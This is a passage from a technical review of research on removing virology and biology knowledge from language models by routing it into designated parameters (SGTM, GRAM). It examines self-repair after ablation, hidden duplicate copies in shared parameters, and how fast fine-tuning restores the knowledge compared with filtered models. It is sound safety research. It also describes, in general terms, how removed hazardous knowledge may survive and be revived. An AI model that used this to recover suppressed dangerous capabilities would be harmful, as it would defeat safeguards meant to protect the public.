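Here λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the opposite verdict). E is a component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part of E that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the rest depends on it. Of the 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a dormant backup would stay flat until the signal was weak and then switch on. For 52 of those 68, γ was negative, so they already opposed the signal in the undamaged model. The team had picked components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

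A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence of a second copy. The definition of leakage avoids this problem because it compares the ablated model with a filtered one, not with the same model before ablation. A neuron that stops opposing a missing signal doesn't give the ablated model any knowledge beyond what a filtered model has.

### Backup skills and stored facts

Some backups do take over a task. In one well-studied case, certain attention heads copy a name from earlier in the prompt, and when researchers ablate those heads, later ones copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda point out that these later heads also copy names in other text without any ablation. They suggest that many layers work by reducing whatever error remains, so a later head does what earlier heads have not done.

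This duplicates a skill rather than a stored fact, since the name is in the prompt. A model also doesn't need a stored copy of a fact it can infer, such as the one about sialic acid. Recall of arbitrary facts, such as where a flu strain was first isolated, is better evidence of storage because a model can't derive them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup components. The method ablates the main components, then holds each remaining component at its output from the intact model so it can't respond to the damage. Any further loss shows how much that component had been compensating. The method found useful backup components in eight models besides GPT-2. In a routed model, it could identify the shared units that respond to ablation, but it would not show whether those units use stored facts.

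The closest evidence of stored duplicates comes from *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which finds that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. A model might use some weights to complete a sentence about sialic acid and others to answer a question about it. Routing might then remove the fact from one task but not the other. The SGTM and GRAM experiments measured loss on running text, so they could have missed knowledge that appears only in answers to questions.

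### Self-repair as models grow

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same text in the same order, so the comparison, unlike the bilingual and GRAM experiments, separates model size from length of training. The models completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, with Mary as the correct answer.

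The team ablated the attention heads that retrieve the name and divided up the result:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in Mary's lead over John, in logits, and D is what the ablated heads had contributed to that lead. R is the gain when heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. B is the extra contribution from all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. The team compared the models at the same damage, D = 0.5. In the table, the split between R and the other repair is calculated from the team's percentages.

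| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed (D) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reduced suppression (R) | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Backup and normalisation (B + N) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Remaining harm (H) | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model ended up slightly better than before the damage, while the largest still showed three quarters of the harm. Most of the difference comes from reduced suppression, which doesn't involve a second copy. The suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to lose.

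The backup response was also weaker in larger models. When the team removed about 0.8 logits, other attention heads offset about 80% of the harm left after reduced suppression in the smallest model, but only 9% in the largest. If stored knowledge followed the same pattern, larger models would hold fewer duplicates, and leakage would tend to fall. But retrieving a name from a prompt is a general skill, and these models had no designated parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about routed knowledge.

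Longer training may strengthen the opposition between layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers partly cancel the output of the layer just before them in five of seven families of open models. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, appeared by 21% (about half a trillion tokens), and then grew stronger. The largest GRAM model was trained on only about 100 billion tokens. If routed models develop the same pattern in longer runs, the drop after ablation may become even less reliable as a measure of what their shared parameters hold.

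### How routing can create a second copy

Routing can duplicate target knowledge when that knowledge appears in text the model processes with the designated parameters switched off. For example, a general history article might mention in one sentence that influenza binds to sialic acid. The virology parameters may absorb most of this fact if they are on, but if they are off, the shared parameters have to learn it, however well the virology parameters already encode it.

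This argument follows from how the methods work, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose fully predicting the fact requires a total of 1, with the designated parameters supplying 0.9 and the shared parameters supplying nothing. Each update adds half of the remaining error to every group that is on. With the designated parameters on, the error is 0.1 and the shared parameters gain 0.05. With them off, the error is 1 and the shared parameters gain 0.5, ten times as much.

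The two main methods differ greatly in how often this happens. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues switched off the biology parameters for a random tenth of the non-biology articles. With the numbers above, the shared parameters would gain 0.095 on average from one passing mention, and more than half of that would come from those articles.

In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, Roland and colleagues switched on one of four modules at random for a fifth of the general batches, so the virology module was on for only 5% of them. The average gain would be about 0.48, so the module would absorb almost nothing from passing mentions. In the experiment with missing labels, however, every module was on for unlabelled text.

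A filtered model that reads the same history article also has no virology module, so it learns about as much from the sentence as GRAM's core does with the module off. Switching off the designated parameters therefore removes routing's advantage over filtering on that article, but doesn't make routing worse than filtering. These duplicates don't show up in the gap between GRAM and filtering because both models have them. Detecting them would require a comparison with a model whose filter had also removed the passing mentions.

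The two copies may not both last. In the schematic example, they add up to 1.4 after the model reads the article with the designated parameters off. Training on the next labelled virology paper corrects this excess by reducing the designated copy from 0.9 to 0.7. If this keeps happening, the fact gradually moves into the shared parameters. But training barely penalizes a real network for being too confident about something that is always true, so it might keep both copies.

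In the experiment with DEMix, absorption disappeared when the designated expert was off, which fits the argument. A more direct test would put invented facts about a fictional virus into both labelled papers and general articles. Researchers could process half of the general articles with the designated parameters on and half with them off, then check which facts survived ablation.

### Relearning biology

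Shilov and colleagues let all parameters change in their fine-tuning test on the Wikipedia model. The table shows how much training each model needed before its biology loss matched an ordinary model's.

| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (no biology articles) | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter (also no articles on neighbouring subjects) | 350 | 92 million |

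RMU shows how fast a model can recover when most of the knowledge is still there, because the team applied it to the fully trained ordinary model and changed only the MLPs in three of its 16 blocks. The filtered models had to learn biology almost from scratch. SGTM took as long as they did, so its shared parameters are unlikely to have held anything close to a full copy of that knowledge.

The test could easily miss a small copy, though. The 92 million tokens are about two thirds of the labelled biology text in the original training set, so the models were mostly learning biology rather than recovering it. Hidden knowledge equivalent to a million tokens of biology text would reduce the number of steps needed by only about four. The elicitation test for GRAM used half a million tokens per field, about two steps here, although it could repeat them many times.

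General damage could also hide a copy by slowing recovery, so the team repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training. They used the weakly filtered model after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000. In this test, SGTM and the weakly filtered model took about the same number of steps to recover. SGTM's biology loss also stayed above the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps.

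However, SGTM's loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that some of the removal was superficial. The shared parameters may have held a partial copy or half of an association, such as a unit that turns a signal from the designated parameters into the word "sialic". Fine-tuning can't easily revive the deleted units, because when all their weights are zero, their gradients are normally zero too. The shared parameters therefore have to rebuild the signal.

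Other explanations don't involve any remaining knowledge. Ablation may have damaged the model's handling of biology text in ways that a few training steps can repair. SGTM also started with a higher biology loss, and loss usually falls fastest when it is high. If SGTM were always 20 steps behind the filtered model, the gap in loss would be wide at first and almost disappear once both curves flattened. Measuring the lag in steps rather than the gap in loss would help rule this out.

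### Why a filtered model is the necessary control

Fast recovery alone can't prove that a model stored a second copy, because a model that can already process English, chemistry and the style of scientific articles can learn biology quickly from the fine-tuning text. Comparing the model with a filtered one controls for this learning.

The comparison is fair only if the filtered model matches the routed one in its other knowledge. The two filtered models differed by 25 steps, perhaps because only one was also trained on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM was trained on those articles too, so the weakly filtered model is the closer match. But ablation removed much of SGTM's knowledge of these subjects, and the second test matched the models only on general subjects such as history and culture. SGTM may therefore have started with less useful background knowledge, which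 would slow its relearning and could offset the benefit of a partial copy.

Testing models on facts that don't appear in the fine-tuning text would separate recovery from new learning more clearly. For example, researchers could fine-tune the models on where some flu strains were first isolated and then ask about others. If the routed model recovered those answers and the filtered one didn't, the routed model must have stored them. The Harry Potter test of NULLs came close by fine-tuning on part of the books and measuring the loss on the rest, but passages from the same books share characters and plot. Shilov and colleagues ran their fine-tuning test at only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models retain more or less of the knowledge they appear to have lost.
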